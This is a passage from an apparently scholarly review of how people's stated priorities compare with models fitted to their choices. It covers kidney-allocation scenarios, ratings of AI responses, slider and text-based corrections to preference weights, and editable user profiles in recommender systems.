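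The evidence that the distance between ratings and fitted importance differed between the groups is borderline. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and the researchers ran two other tests on the same accounts. The sentence describing the result is missing a word, but the explanation that follows makes sense only if the distance was largest for the two groups who answered most consistently. Keswani and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that these people relied on very few features but reported that more were relevant.

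The arithmetic may explain some of this. Suppose someone decides entirely by life years, rates that feature 3, the maximum, and rates each of the other seven features 1. Life years then get 3 of the 10 rating points, or 30%, although their fitted share is 100%. If another person relies equally on all eight features and rates each of them 2, every share is 12.5% in both lists and the distance is zero. The first person correctly rated life years highest and exaggerated the other features only slightly on the original scale. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, people who used a single attribute scored especially well, partly because the correlation is higher when someone picks out the right attribute.

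The groups did not differ significantly in how far their rankings or their texts were from the fitted importance (p = 0.65 and p = 0.25). This doesn't show that the rankings and texts were accurate, because all four groups could have been equally wrong. Some groups were also so small that the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the text question was optional. The comparison is better evidence that the format affects the apparent gap than that any group knows itself well.

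### Why an account and a model might disagree

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that studies of self-insight involve two attempts to recover the same decision process, one by fitting a model to the person's choices and the other by asking the person to describe their own model. Either attempt can fail, so a mismatch does not by itself show a lack of insight. Chen, Zheng and Zhu apply this idea on a large scale, using ratings of AI responses instead of decisions about patients.

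Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that AI responses had attributes such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 scored responses. The researchers asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also favoured it more when scoring. They measured each of seven attributes in three ways.

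| Measure | What it meant for "factual and informative" | Extra reward from people who prioritised the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 points |
| Combination of text features | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted how factual people found a response | 0.33 points |
| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found the responses of the same model | 0.85 points |

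The last column is an average over the seven attributes. Stated priorities matched people's scores when the measure was other people's perceptions, but not at all when it was a text proxy. The match with perceptions was modest on a scale that runs to 100. The strongest influence was the length of a response, which was not in the opening survey. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 5.6 points to a response's score.

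After each conversation, participants wrote comments in their own words, and the researchers used software to find requests for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The ranking implied by a person's seven priorities did not predict the weight they gave length. The software missed roughly four out of five requests, so these findings are based only on the ones it detected. Still, they suggest that people can describe a concrete preference fairly well even when it can't be predicted from their abstract priorities.

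Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for a weak match between priorities and scores, which may all be partly true.

Participants' priorities matched their scores when the measure was based on other people's perceptions, which counts against a complete lack of insight into what they reward. But a proper test of how much each person knows needs reliable weights for that person, and the study did not have them. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into random halves, the weights from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so few conversations, even if people do differ in stable ways. Adding personal information also barely improved predictions of new choices.

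A second possibility, for which the evidence is fairly good, is that the researchers' measures don't capture what people mean by the attributes they name. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response, while longer responses did seem more factual to them. Someone who says that facts matter and then rewards long answers may therefore be acting consistently, because the long answers look more factual to them. The match also improved as the measures came closer to people's perceptions, although only the difference between the text proxies and other people's perceptions was statistically significant.

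This problem is smaller in kidney scenarios because people rate the same features they saw on the screen, but it recurs when they explain their choices in free text. "I chose whoever would benefit most" could refer to life years, the chance of rejection, working hours or all three, and a researcher who codes it as life years alone may create a mismatch that the person would not recognise.

The better match could also come from averaging. Other people's perceptions combine many judgments, which makes them more reliable than the combination of text features. Some models may also have seemed better at everything. When Chen and colleagues removed this general quality from the perceptions, people still rewarded the attributes they had prioritised, though the extra reward fell to 0.29 points. When they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the match disappeared. So general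 quality is not the whole explanation, but we can't tell from the study how much of the advantage comes from the reliability of averages. For a single person with a few dozen answers, unreliable weights are a serious alternative to any explanation based on insight.

Finally, a person's weights may depend on the case. Participants gave length more weight when their own message was long and when the topic was controversial. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, so no single number could describe what someone wanted. This may also be true of the kidney participant P4, since life years seemed to matter to P4 only for patients without dependents. If P4 called life years "fairly important", that would be too low for patients without dependents and too high for patients with them. A linear model's single weight would be wrong in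 the same way, so the model and P4's account could agree while both were wrong. It would be a fairer test to ask P4 about the two kinds of patient separately and compare each answer with the matching line on the model's graph.

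## Taking corrections with sliders

When a model differs from a person's account, researchers can easily let the person change the model with a slider. But they can use a slider to ask three different questions, and software has to treat the answers differently.

| What the slider sets | Example question | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| The strength of one preference | How strongly do you prefer that A gets the kidney, rather than B? | Roughly how far apart two scores are |
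| A feature's weight | How much should each dependent count? | The size of one weight, in every case at once |
| A summary profile | How much should lifestyle count overall? | Which way to move several weights together |

### Grading a single comparison

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people grade each comparison on a slider. The middle means no preference, and the ends, −1 and 1, mean a strong preference for one option or the other. Their model assumes that people place the slider in proportion to the difference between the two scores, with some random error:

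position = (score of A − score of B) / s

Here s is the difference at which a person pushes the slider all the way to the end. Some people do this at smaller differences than others, so the software estimates s along with the weights.

For the person who gives 0.8 points to each dependent and 0.1 to each life year, A scores 0.6 higher in the first pair, where A has two more dependents but B would gain ten more years. A scores 1.6 higher in the second pair, where A has two more dependents and nothing else differs.

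| s | Position for the first pair | Position for the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 (the end) |

In the first two rows, the first slider position is three eighths of the second. That ratio requires one dependent to be worth exactly eight life years, so two error-free answers determine the trade-off. Two ordinary choices would have established only that a dependent is worth more than five years. In the last row, the slider has reached the end of its range, so the answers only narrow a dependent's worth to between 5 and 12.5 years.

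In simulations with ten features, the slider produced weights closer to the true ones than a three-way choice of A, B or "about equal" did, whichever method the software used to pick its questions. After 20 questions, the difference was roughly 0.1 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, who taught a robot how to serve a drink. After ten answers, models trained on slider positions were much better than those trained on three-way choices at predicting where people would put the slider on ten new comparisons. When the software picked informative questions, the log-likelihood was −29 for the slider and −46 for the three-way choice. If these are natural logarithms, giving equal probability to all 21 slider positions would score about −30, so the slider-trained models were hardly better than that at predicting exact positions,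 and the others probably gave too much probability to wrong positions. Participants were no more satisfied with what the robot learned from the slider, and they found the slider harder to use. They rated its ease of use at 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.5 or 4.6 for the three-way choice.

Later methods measure the strength of a preference in other ways. In one, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), people say which of two comparisons is easier and then answer only that one. *ResponseRank* itself infers strength from information recorded alongside ordinary answers. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5, and treated less confident answers as noisier.

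A person can be confident in a preference without holding it strongly. They may be certain that a patient who would gain one extra year should get the kidney, and still think that the year matters very little. Zhang and colleagues' model handles this correctly, because it treats a confident answer as good evidence about which score is higher, not about how much higher it is. A graded slider left in the middle is ambiguous, because the person might be indifferent or conflicted. Flanigan and Si argue that a model should distinguish these two states.

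### Changing a weight

A weight set with a slider applies to every case. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that re-ranks a person's Twitter feed using 19 sliders, one for each of a set of basic human values. Each slider runs from −1 to 1. If someone sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post has to express personal security four times as strongly as another expresses tradition for the two to rank equally.

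In that system the sliders are the whole model. In a decision model, the person's choices have already produced a weight, and the software has to combine it with the slider setting. One way is to treat the two as noisy measurements of the same quantity and average them according to their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

combined weight = (choice precision × choice weight + slider precision × slider weight) / (choice precision + slider precision)

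Suppose the choices suggest a weight of 0.8 per dependent with a precision of 4, and the person sets the slider to 0.2. The last column of the table shows the prediction for the pair where A has two more dependents and B would gain ten more years.

| Slider precision | Combined weight | P(choose A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (slider ignored) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

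The person's choices and slider setting are the same in every row. The researchers' trust in the slider decides which patient the model favours.

That trust can be expressed as a number of answers. In a Bradley–Terry model, each choice adds about p(1 − p)x² to the precision of a weight, where p is the predicted probability of choosing A and x is the difference between the patients on that feature. For the pair above, that is 0.23 × 4, or about 0.9. If the other weights are known, a slider setting with a precision of 1 counts as much as about one such answer, and a setting with a precision of 16 counts as much as about 17. The slider loses influence as the person answers more questions. With four times as many similar answers, the choices would have a precision of 16, and a slider with a precision of 1 would only bring the weight down to 0.76.

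Software can do the averaging while it fits the model, by subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood:

penalty = (slider precision / 2) × (weight − slider weight)²

This makes the slider setting a feedback prior. The averaging formula is exact only when both uncertainties follow a bell curve, so it is an approximation for a Bradley–Terry model.

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a similar update for limits instead of weights. A doctor planning radiation treatment might ask for at least 95% coverage of the tumour, and the software treats that figure as a noisy reading of the limit the doctor wants. It assumes the same amount of noise every time, so a careless adjustment counts as much as a careful one. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) suggest giving more influence to people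 with more expertise. They propose sliders and draggable bars that would let a doctor say, for example, that a blood test mattered twice as much as a fever in one diagnosis. They warn that such values may contradict each other from case to case, and have not tested the idea with users.

Researchers can test how much to trust the sliders by fitting the model with several slider precisions, including zero, and checking which one best predicts held-out choices. One person's answers are probably too few for this, so it makes more sense to choose one precision for a whole group. If a precision of zero predicts best, the sliders are not helping prediction.

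That test can reject a correction the person was right to make. Someone who drags the weight on obesity to zero because they think it shouldn't count may still be influenced by it, and the edit would then make the model worse at predicting their held-out choices. It makes sense to ask people whether they are correcting the model's description of how they decide or stating how they would like to decide, and to keep the second kind of edit in a separate version of the model.

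### Adjusting a whole profile

A profile slider moves several weights at once. In a kidney model, a "lifestyle" slider might multiply the weights on drinking, obesity and past crimes by the same number. The slider is quick to use, but it keeps the ratios between the three weights fixed, so a person can't use it to make drinking count more and obesity less. The researchers also have to decide which features belong together. For example, interviewees who held patients responsible for their drinking would be more likely to group it with past crimes than those who worried that drinking would damage the new kidney.

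*Elicitive User Interfaces* reports a trial of profile sliders with three people. They used software that generates custom apps and asks questions as it goes, for six or seven sessions over three or four days. The researchers used their behaviour and survey answers to build a profile of how each person liked to be questioned, on six scales such as how often the software asks and how insistently. All three broadly agreed with their profiles. They also preferred sliders for the six scales to a checklist of individual question types, which one called "extra effort".

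Their agreement is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate. The researchers used each person's first three sessions to predict whether that person would respond to questions in later sessions. For two participants, these predictions were only slightly better than ones based on all three people's data, and for the third they were slightly worse. A person's own history was more useful for predicting how they felt about being asked. The study did not test whether moving the sliders improved any prediction.

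### How well hand-made settings match learned ones

Zhang and colleagues' study gives an idea of how closely people's own adjustments agree with a model of their choices. Thirteen people each compared 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller, and software used their choices to estimate how much each person would like any combination of four settings, such as intensity and rhythm. Each person then tuned the vibration by hand. On average, a person's favourite ranked at the 81st percentile of their learned model, whereas a random signal would average the 50th.

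The remaining gap could be the model's error or the person's. The model correctly predicted 92% of choices in a separate test, but that test had only four comparisons per person, mostly between signals with very different predicted appeal. Asking people to compare their hand-tuned favourite with the model's recommendation would help show which was better, but the study reports no such comparison. Participants also adjusted the vibration itself and could feel the result, so setting an abstract weight on dependents is probably harder.

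*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared a slider with other ways of telling a chatbot what you want. Fourteen people first rated their own preferences, such as between budget and luxury gifts, and the researchers measured how well the chatbot's suggestions matched those ratings.

| How the chatbot learned the preference | Correlation with the person's own rating |
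|---|---|
| Choosing between pairs of responses beforehand | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Inference from the conversation | 0.26 |
| Ordinary prompting only | 0.11 |

The pairwise choices seem to have done best, but the setting they produced barely correlated with what the chatbot then suggested (0.04). At least one participant got the wrong setting and corrected it by typing requests, so the 0.59 partly reflects what people wrote. With 14 participants, the difference between 0.59 and 0.46 could easily be chance.

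Few studies have directly tested whether weight sliders improve prediction. The closest is Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of ratings of AI responses, where adding people's importance ratings to a shared model did not detectably improve its predictions of held-out rankings. Those people had set their sliders before seeing any responses, so they were not correcting a fitted model. Edits improved accuracy in two experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, each with about 450 people, but the participants edited inferences written in words.

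The Twitter study tested whether 250 people could recognise the results of their own slider settings. Each person saw two versions of their feed and had to say which one had been ranked with their settings. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 73% for people who had changed one slider and 62% for those who had changed more than one.

None of these studies had people correct the weights fitted to their own choices and then tested the corrected model on new choices. A study that did so should also compare using the sliders with spending the same few minutes on more ordinary questions.

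### Where sliders go wrong

The numbers on a slider may not mean the same thing to the person and the software. One of the chatbot users worried about "picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". The meaning can also shift during a session. Zhang and colleagues note that a person may rate a vibration 5 early on, then rate the same one 3 after feeling a wider range. In a kidney model, "0.8" means nothing to most people, so it would be better to label the slider with a trade-off, such as "one dependent counts as much as eight years of life". The software could also show a pair of patients for whom the new setting changes the decision.

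Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose that in the questions, patients who would gain more years nearly always have a lower chance of rejecting the kidney. The choices then show how much the two features matter together, but not how much each matters, and the software might give each a weight of 0.5. If the person drags the rejection slider to zero and the software changes nothing else, the combined effect is halved and predictions for typical patients get worse. If the software refits the model, the weight on life years rises to about 1, moving a slider the person didn't touch. Refitting is right for someone who considers only life years, but wrong for someone who thinks the model gives both features too much weight. The software should therefore show the second change and ask about it, which can supply information that the choices lack.

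People may also push every slider towards the top, as they do with importance ratings. If they raise all the weights by the same proportion, the trade-offs stay the same and the model only describes someone who chooses more consistently, which is unlikely to be what they meant. Software can avoid this by keeping the total fixed, so that raising one weight lowers the others.

Finally, a slider that starts at the fitted value may anchor the person to it. Suppose someone would have answered 0.2 without seeing the fitted value, but sees that it is 0.8 and drags the slider only halfway, to 0.5. If the choices and the slider both have a precision of 4, the combined weight is 0.65 instead of the 0.50 that the original answer would have given. The choices in effect count twice, once directly and once through their influence on the slider setting. These studies don't measure the size of this effect.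 Researchers could measure it by starting the slider at the fitted value for some people and at a neutral point for others, or avoid the effect by asking for a setting before showing the model.

An untouched slider is also hard to interpret. In the larger of the two studies in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, which had 12 participants, people were about as glad to see the suggestions they ignored as the ones they acted on, sometimes because they were happy with what they already had. Others may not have looked closely. The software should treat an untouched slider as no answer, rather than as agreement, unless the person confirms the weight.

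## Taking corrections in words

Sliders work only when a model already has features for them to control, but many decisions come as plain descriptions, such as a dilemma about whether to report a colleague. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to find and name the features in such descriptions. People then correct short sentences about what they value, and software adjusts the weights to match. Other systems store a description of the person as ordinary text instead of weights. The person can rewrite this text, and a language model uses it to make predictions.

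### Finding and naming the dimensions

The method relies on a text encoder, a neural network that turns a description into a list of numbers (4,096 of them here) so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A Bradley–Terry model could give each number its own weight, but 20 choices are far too few to settle 4,096 weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues replace the 4,096 numbers with ten named dimensions, which they find in five stages:

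1. Sample pairs. Software draws 100 pairs of options, some with similar descriptions and some with very different ones.
2. Collect reasons. A language model lists five reasons why someone might choose each option. Its instructions ask for general tastes, such as being drawn to slow-building tension, rather than remarks about the two films in front of it.
3. Condense. The model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and turns the most common ones into dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
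4. Score the options. The model compares pairs of options on one dimension at a time and picks the one with more of that quality, or calls the difference negligible. It judges each pair twice, in both orders, and software drops the verdicts that disagree. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining verdicts gives every option a score.
5. Find the direction. A regression finds the combination of the encoder's numbers that best reproduces those scores. Software can then place any new option on the dimension from its description alone.

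The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference. The film dimensions included emotional depth, humour and visual spectacle.

The names of the ten dimensions should be interpreted with some caution. A language model derived them from reasons it had imagined, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not check them against an independent list of moral considerations. Participants couldn't add a dimension, although the kidney interviews suggest that some would have wanted to. Few people would admit to downplaying "moral integrity". "Informality" here means avoiding courts and official procedures, not having a casual manner. To reduce misunderstandings, the researchers first asked participants five practice questions about which of two options had more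 of a named quality, and immediately told them whether they were right.

### What the person sees and corrects

After each choice, the screen shows the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's range. A sentence about each dimension places the person at one of five levels, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". For dilemmas, the levels are "downplay", "underweight", "are neutral about", "value" and "prioritise". For films, they run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

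The level depends only on how far apart the two options are. If someone picks a much more traditional action, the screen describes them as prioritising tradition, even if they picked it because it was also more honest. The person is therefore correcting a guess about why they made one choice, rather than a weight fitted to all their choices. With 20 choices and ten dimensions, each dimension comes up six times on average.

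Wojtowicz and colleagues tested two ways of correcting these guesses. Some participants could affirm or remove each sentence, while others could move it to any of the five levels.

Suppose four pairs each differ by one unit on tradition, and a person picks the more traditional action three times. The screen displays three statements that they prioritise tradition and one that they downplay it. But tradition counts slightly against an action for this person, who picked those three actions because they were more honest. Here we can represent the levels by the numbers −1, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1.

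- With affirm or remove, the person removes all four sentences. Each removal counts as 0, so the average is 0.
- With five levels, the person picks "underweight" every time, so the average is −0.4.

A person can't use the first method to express a mild dislike, because the software handles every removed sentence the same way, whether it was irrelevant, too strong or backwards.

The software then multiplies all ten averages by the same number, so that together they are as large as the weights fitted to the choices alone. The scaled averages are the feedback prior. We can suppose this step turns −0.4 into −0.5.

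### The fitting formula

The software picks the weights that make this total as small as possible:

total = −Σ log P(the person's choice) + (λ/2) Σ w² + (μ/2) Σ (w − prior)²

The first sum runs over the choices, and the other two run over the dimensions, each with its own weight w.

- The first term is large when the weights make the person's actual choices improbable. P is the Bradley–Terry probability.
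- The second term pulls every weight towards zero, so that a handful of choices can't produce extreme weights. The number λ sets the strength of this pull.
- The third term pulls each weight towards the feedback prior. The number μ does the same job as slider precision.

Here are the three terms for two possible weights on tradition, with a prior of −0.5, λ = 0.01 and μ = 2.

| Term | Weight of 1.1 | Weight of 0 |
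|---|---|---|
| Poor fit to the four choices | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Pull towards zero | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pull towards the prior | 2.56 | 0.25 |
| Total | 4.82 | 3.02 |

The choices alone favour a weight of about 1.1, but the correction penalises that weight much more than a weight of 0. The next table gives the best weight for several values of μ and the predicted probability that the person will choose the more traditional option in another pair like these.

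| μ | All four sentences removed (prior 0) | "Underweight" every time (prior −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (corrections ignored) | 1.08, probability 0.75 | 1.08, probability 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.96, probability 0.72 | 0.91, probability 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.33, probability 0.58 | 0.00, probability 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17, probability 0.54 | −0.25, probability 0.44 |

At μ = 5, the correction outweighs the choices and the model predicts the less traditional option.

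Because the software rescales the prior, someone who exaggerates all their answers in the same proportion gets the same prior as if they hadn't, which is useful. But if a person removes almost every sentence, the software scales up the few they kept. A dimension that never appears on screen also has a prior of zero, so the third term treats it as though the person had said it doesn't matter.

### What the two experiments found

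Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited participants online. In one experiment, 450 people decided which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Each person made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model to 19 of these choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every choice.

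In the groups that only made choices, the named dimensions predicted 8.1 percentage points more of the dilemma choices and 6.8 points more of the film choices than ten random directions did. A stronger baseline was the ten directions that capture the most variation between the descriptions. These directions have no readable meaning. The named dimensions predicted better than they did on dilemmas and about as well on films, so using readable dimensions doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

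The other groups, of about 150 people each, also corrected the sentences. The table shows how much accuracy their corrections added compared with using the named dimensions alone, and how strongly they preferred a summary of the corrected model to one of the uncorrected model. They rated their preference on a six-point scale, with positive numbers favouring the corrected model.

| Group | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for corrected summary |
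|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

The live settings were the values of λ and μ that the website used to show people their results during the experiment. The researchers found the tuned settings by searching for values that worked well on four fifths of the participants, then tested them on the rest.

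With only a few choices to learn from, the model with corrections did much better than the one without, but the two converged as choices accumulated. A slider setting also loses influence as the number of choices grows. Corrections therefore seem most valuable when people have little patience for questions, but neither experiment compared making corrections with spending the same time on more choices.

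Some of the improvement might come from the way the software builds the prior, even if people's edits added little. The choices determined what the sentences said, so a prior built from affirmed sentences partly repeats the choices. Accepting every sentence automatically and measuring the gain would settle this, but the experiments didn't include that comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues also don't say whether the prior leaves out sentences shown after the choice being predicted. Including them could inflate the gain, because they contain information about that choice.

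### How much the corrections should count

The live system used μ = 2 for dilemmas and μ = 1 for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose these values to keep the summaries on screen stable, not to maximise accuracy. They conclude that the values pulled the weights too strongly towards the corrections. When they later tried a range of values on all the participants, the best μ was 0.3 for five levels on dilemmas, 0.1 for five levels on films, and 0.01 for affirm or remove on films. The live system therefore weighted the corrections about 7 to 100 times too heavily in those groups.

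The exception was the remaining group, affirm or remove on dilemmas, where the best μ was 5, higher than the live value. But that result came from a version that used only the direction of each kept sentence and ignored its strength, so the number assigned to each level of strength may matter as much as μ.

The gain in this group also varied a lot with the settings. It was 1.8 points live and 2.5 at the best value in the search that fixed λ at 0.01. The headline figure of 4.5 came from a search that also varied λ and nearly always selected 0.001. This smaller λ weakens the pull towards zero, which makes a model fitted to 19 choices less stable. If the uncorrected model used the same λ, as seems likely, it would have been easier to improve on. Corrections probably help on dilemmas, but 4.5 points looks like the top of the plausible range.

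For a new kind of decision, Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to choose μ, which is a drawback for a method that is otherwise mostly automatic.

### Why people endorse models that predict no better

People who affirmed or removed sentences about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, although their corrections did not improve accuracy. With the live settings, which produced the summaries people judged, all four groups preferred the corrected version, but only one had a significant gain in accuracy.

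People may have preferred the corrected summary because they recognised their own edits in it, which the other summary doesn't include. If so, they were endorsing their edits more than the model. Researchers could test this by adding a third summary that lists the edits without any fitting. If people liked it as much as the corrected one, their preference would be weak evidence about the fitted weights.

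A summary can also become more accurate without changing many predictions. Suppose the choices suggest that someone loves emotional depth and likes humour, but the person says humour makes no difference to them. After the correction, the model still makes the same prediction whenever emotional depth decides the choice. The simulations of forced choices also showed that a model can often reach the right decision with the wrong weights.

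Finally, people may describe the taste they would like to have. Someone can sincerely value historical authenticity and still want a comedy tonight.

Participants also rated two predictions, one from each model, on new pairs where the models usually disagreed. They rated the corrected model's prediction as more accurate in all four groups, by 0.43 to 0.81 points on a six-point scale. This is some evidence that the corrected model does better when the two disagree. But each person rated only one prediction per model, and saw the predicted option highlighted without first making their own choice.

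Studies of recommender systems have found similar gaps. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer to rate descriptions of their musical taste that language models had written from their listening histories. People rated their own descriptions above those of strangers, but their ratings were only weakly related to how well a recommender could use the descriptions to find songs they had played. Longer listening histories improved recommendations for two of the three language models but made no clear difference to the ratings. One participant said their description left out genres they loved but rarely streamed "because I don't know how to find good tracks". A model trained on that person's behaviour would be accurate and still omit something they care about.

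The opposite error is common too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model infers a person's interests from their activity and lists them as short phrases, and the person can add or suppress phrases. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 listed interests, they called about 88.5% accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected things the person had watched without being interested, and another 29% reflected passing interests. In these cases, the software may have described their behaviour correctly.

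When people did ask for a topic, their reactions were mixed. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a declared interest, compared with 9.90% of the others, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. These are simple comparisons between different videos, so the declarations may not have caused the differences. Still, whether the requests seem to have improved recommendations depends on whether a system measures likes or watching time.

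*SciNUP* (2025) notes that developers of text profiles usually judge a profile's quality only by how well it performs in recommendation. It is better to report accuracy and the person's endorsement separately, because a failure in each needs a different remedy. If a model predicts well but the person rejects it, collecting more choices will probably not help, since the person may object to the choices themselves. If the person endorses a model that predicts badly, they may have described an aspiration, and whoever uses the model has to decide whether to act on the aspiration or the habit.

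### Profiles that a language model reads directly

Ten dimensions with five levels each leave out much of what people say about their decisions, such as "Waiting time matters only after five years" or "I mind drinking less if the patient has had treatment". A free-text profile can include both. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed that recommenders represent each user entirely in text short and clear enough for the user to review and edit.

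Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much such a text can hold. One language model read a person's answers to questions about topics such as politics, hate speech or morality, and wrote a profile of the values behind them. A second model read only the profile and predicted the person's other answers. The researchers measured prediction error with no information about the person, with the profile, and with the original answers:

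share kept = (error with nothing − error with profile) / (error with nothing − error with answers)

If the three errors were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, for example, the profile would keep 0.15 of the 0.20 reduction in error, or 75%. In the four large datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70%. Profiles by smaller models were less informative, so current models may well do better.

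A profile could improve predictions for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and editing it would then be useless. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions about the same question and asking it to match each profile to its prediction. For example, the prediction that someone would call refusing a vaccine immoral should go with a profile stressing the collective good rather than one stressing individual liberty. Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The second model therefore seems to respond to what profiles mean, at least when they differ a lot. However, a person's edit is usually much smaller than the difference between two people's profiles.

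Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could edit their profiles, but nobody did so in this study. They leave the question of whether people feel well represented to later work. They also warn that several sets of values can explain the same answers and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Writing the values out lets people see which set the model picked, but doesn't make that set more likely to be right.

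### When an edit doesn't do what it says

A person who reads a clear sentence about themselves will naturally assume that changing it changes the predictions. This can fail in several ways.

Editing a written profile may change all of a system's predictions equally. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) presented a system that predicts film ratings from an editable profile. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed most of its results but found that edits were nearly useless. They replaced a profile that favoured romantic comedies with one that favoured crime and mystery, then predicted ratings for 330 romance, action and crime films. Predicted ratings rose by about 0.07 points in all three genres, with no significant difference between them. The share of crime films in the top 50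 rose from 28% to 30%.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training. The system was trained only on films that people had chosen and rated, so it had no examples of films that didn't suit someone. It could do well by learning which people give high ratings and which films receive them. The profile mostly indicated how generously the person rated films. The same interface might work if developers trained the system to rank films people chose above films they didn't.

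Software can also respond to a correction by moving its predictions in the wrong direction. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) simulated edits to user profiles by adding sentences such as one saying that the user does not want to see mystery films. They tested 94 genres and content warnings with ten profiles each, and measured how often a film with the unwanted quality ranked above one without it. When software ranked films by how similar their encoded descriptions were to the encoded profile, this happened 4.7 percentage points more often after the edit. Mentioning mystery made the profile more similar to mystery films, and the "not" made too little difference. When a language model scored the films instead, it happened 2.7 points less often, a small effect for such a plain request.

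Finally, the model may interpret a sentence correctly but lack the facts to apply it. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies had almost no effect, probably because the model often couldn't identify those films from a title and short description. When Zhou and colleagues added the relevant fact to each description, the effect of requests to avoid content covered by the warnings grew from 1.7 to 17 points. They used a small language model from 2024. A current one would have more information about films, but its only information about an invented patient would still come from the scenario.

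Guo and colleagues avoid some of these problems by letting people edit only their declared interests. Each interest is a short phrase that the software can trace through every stage of recommendation, so engineers can check whether a request had any effect. On average, 79.6% of a person's newly declared interests were followed by a matching video the same day. In a randomised test, turning off the parts of the system that act on declarations lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. The system would have shown many matching videos anyway, so the 79.6% figure overstates the effect of the requests.

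The three kinds of correction compare as follows.

| | Named dimensions | Interest phrases | Free-text profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can express | Direction and strength on a fixed list | Topics to add or suppress | Anything, including exceptions and reasons |
| What an edit does | Shifts a prior, which later choices can outweigh | Overrides later inferences until the person changes it | Depends on how the model reads it |
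| How a misreading shows up | A weight moves the wrong way | Requested items don't appear, or suppressed ones return | Predictions change in the wrong cases, or not at all |

The second row matters when someone states how they want to decide, as in the earlier example of setting the weight on obesity to zero. Later choices shouldn't undo such a correction, so Meta's approach seems better suited to it.

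Researchers can catch a misread sentence in a free-text profile by comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit on a few cases chosen to test that sentence. Flanigan and Si propose collecting priorities in words first, which is untested and would need a similar check. Suppose someone adds "I don't hold past drinking against patients who have quit" to a kidney profile. The table shows how the model's preference for the patient who never drank should change, and how it would change under two misreadings.

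| Test pair, otherwise equal | Correct reading | Read as "drinking doesn't matter" | Only the topic of drinking registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drank or still drinks | Unchanged | Weaker | Stronger |
| Never drank or has quit | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Neither ever drank | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The first pair distinguishes all three readings. Software could also show the person a few decisions that the edit reversed and ask whether they meant to reverse them. This would catch mistakes in the person's wording as well as in the model's reading of it.

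This check works only if the cases include whether each patient has quit, and the kidney scenarios don't. A model with sliders has no slider for the sentence, so the missing feature is obvious. A language model will still take the sentence as input, and its predictions may then rest on guesses about which patients the sentence applies to.

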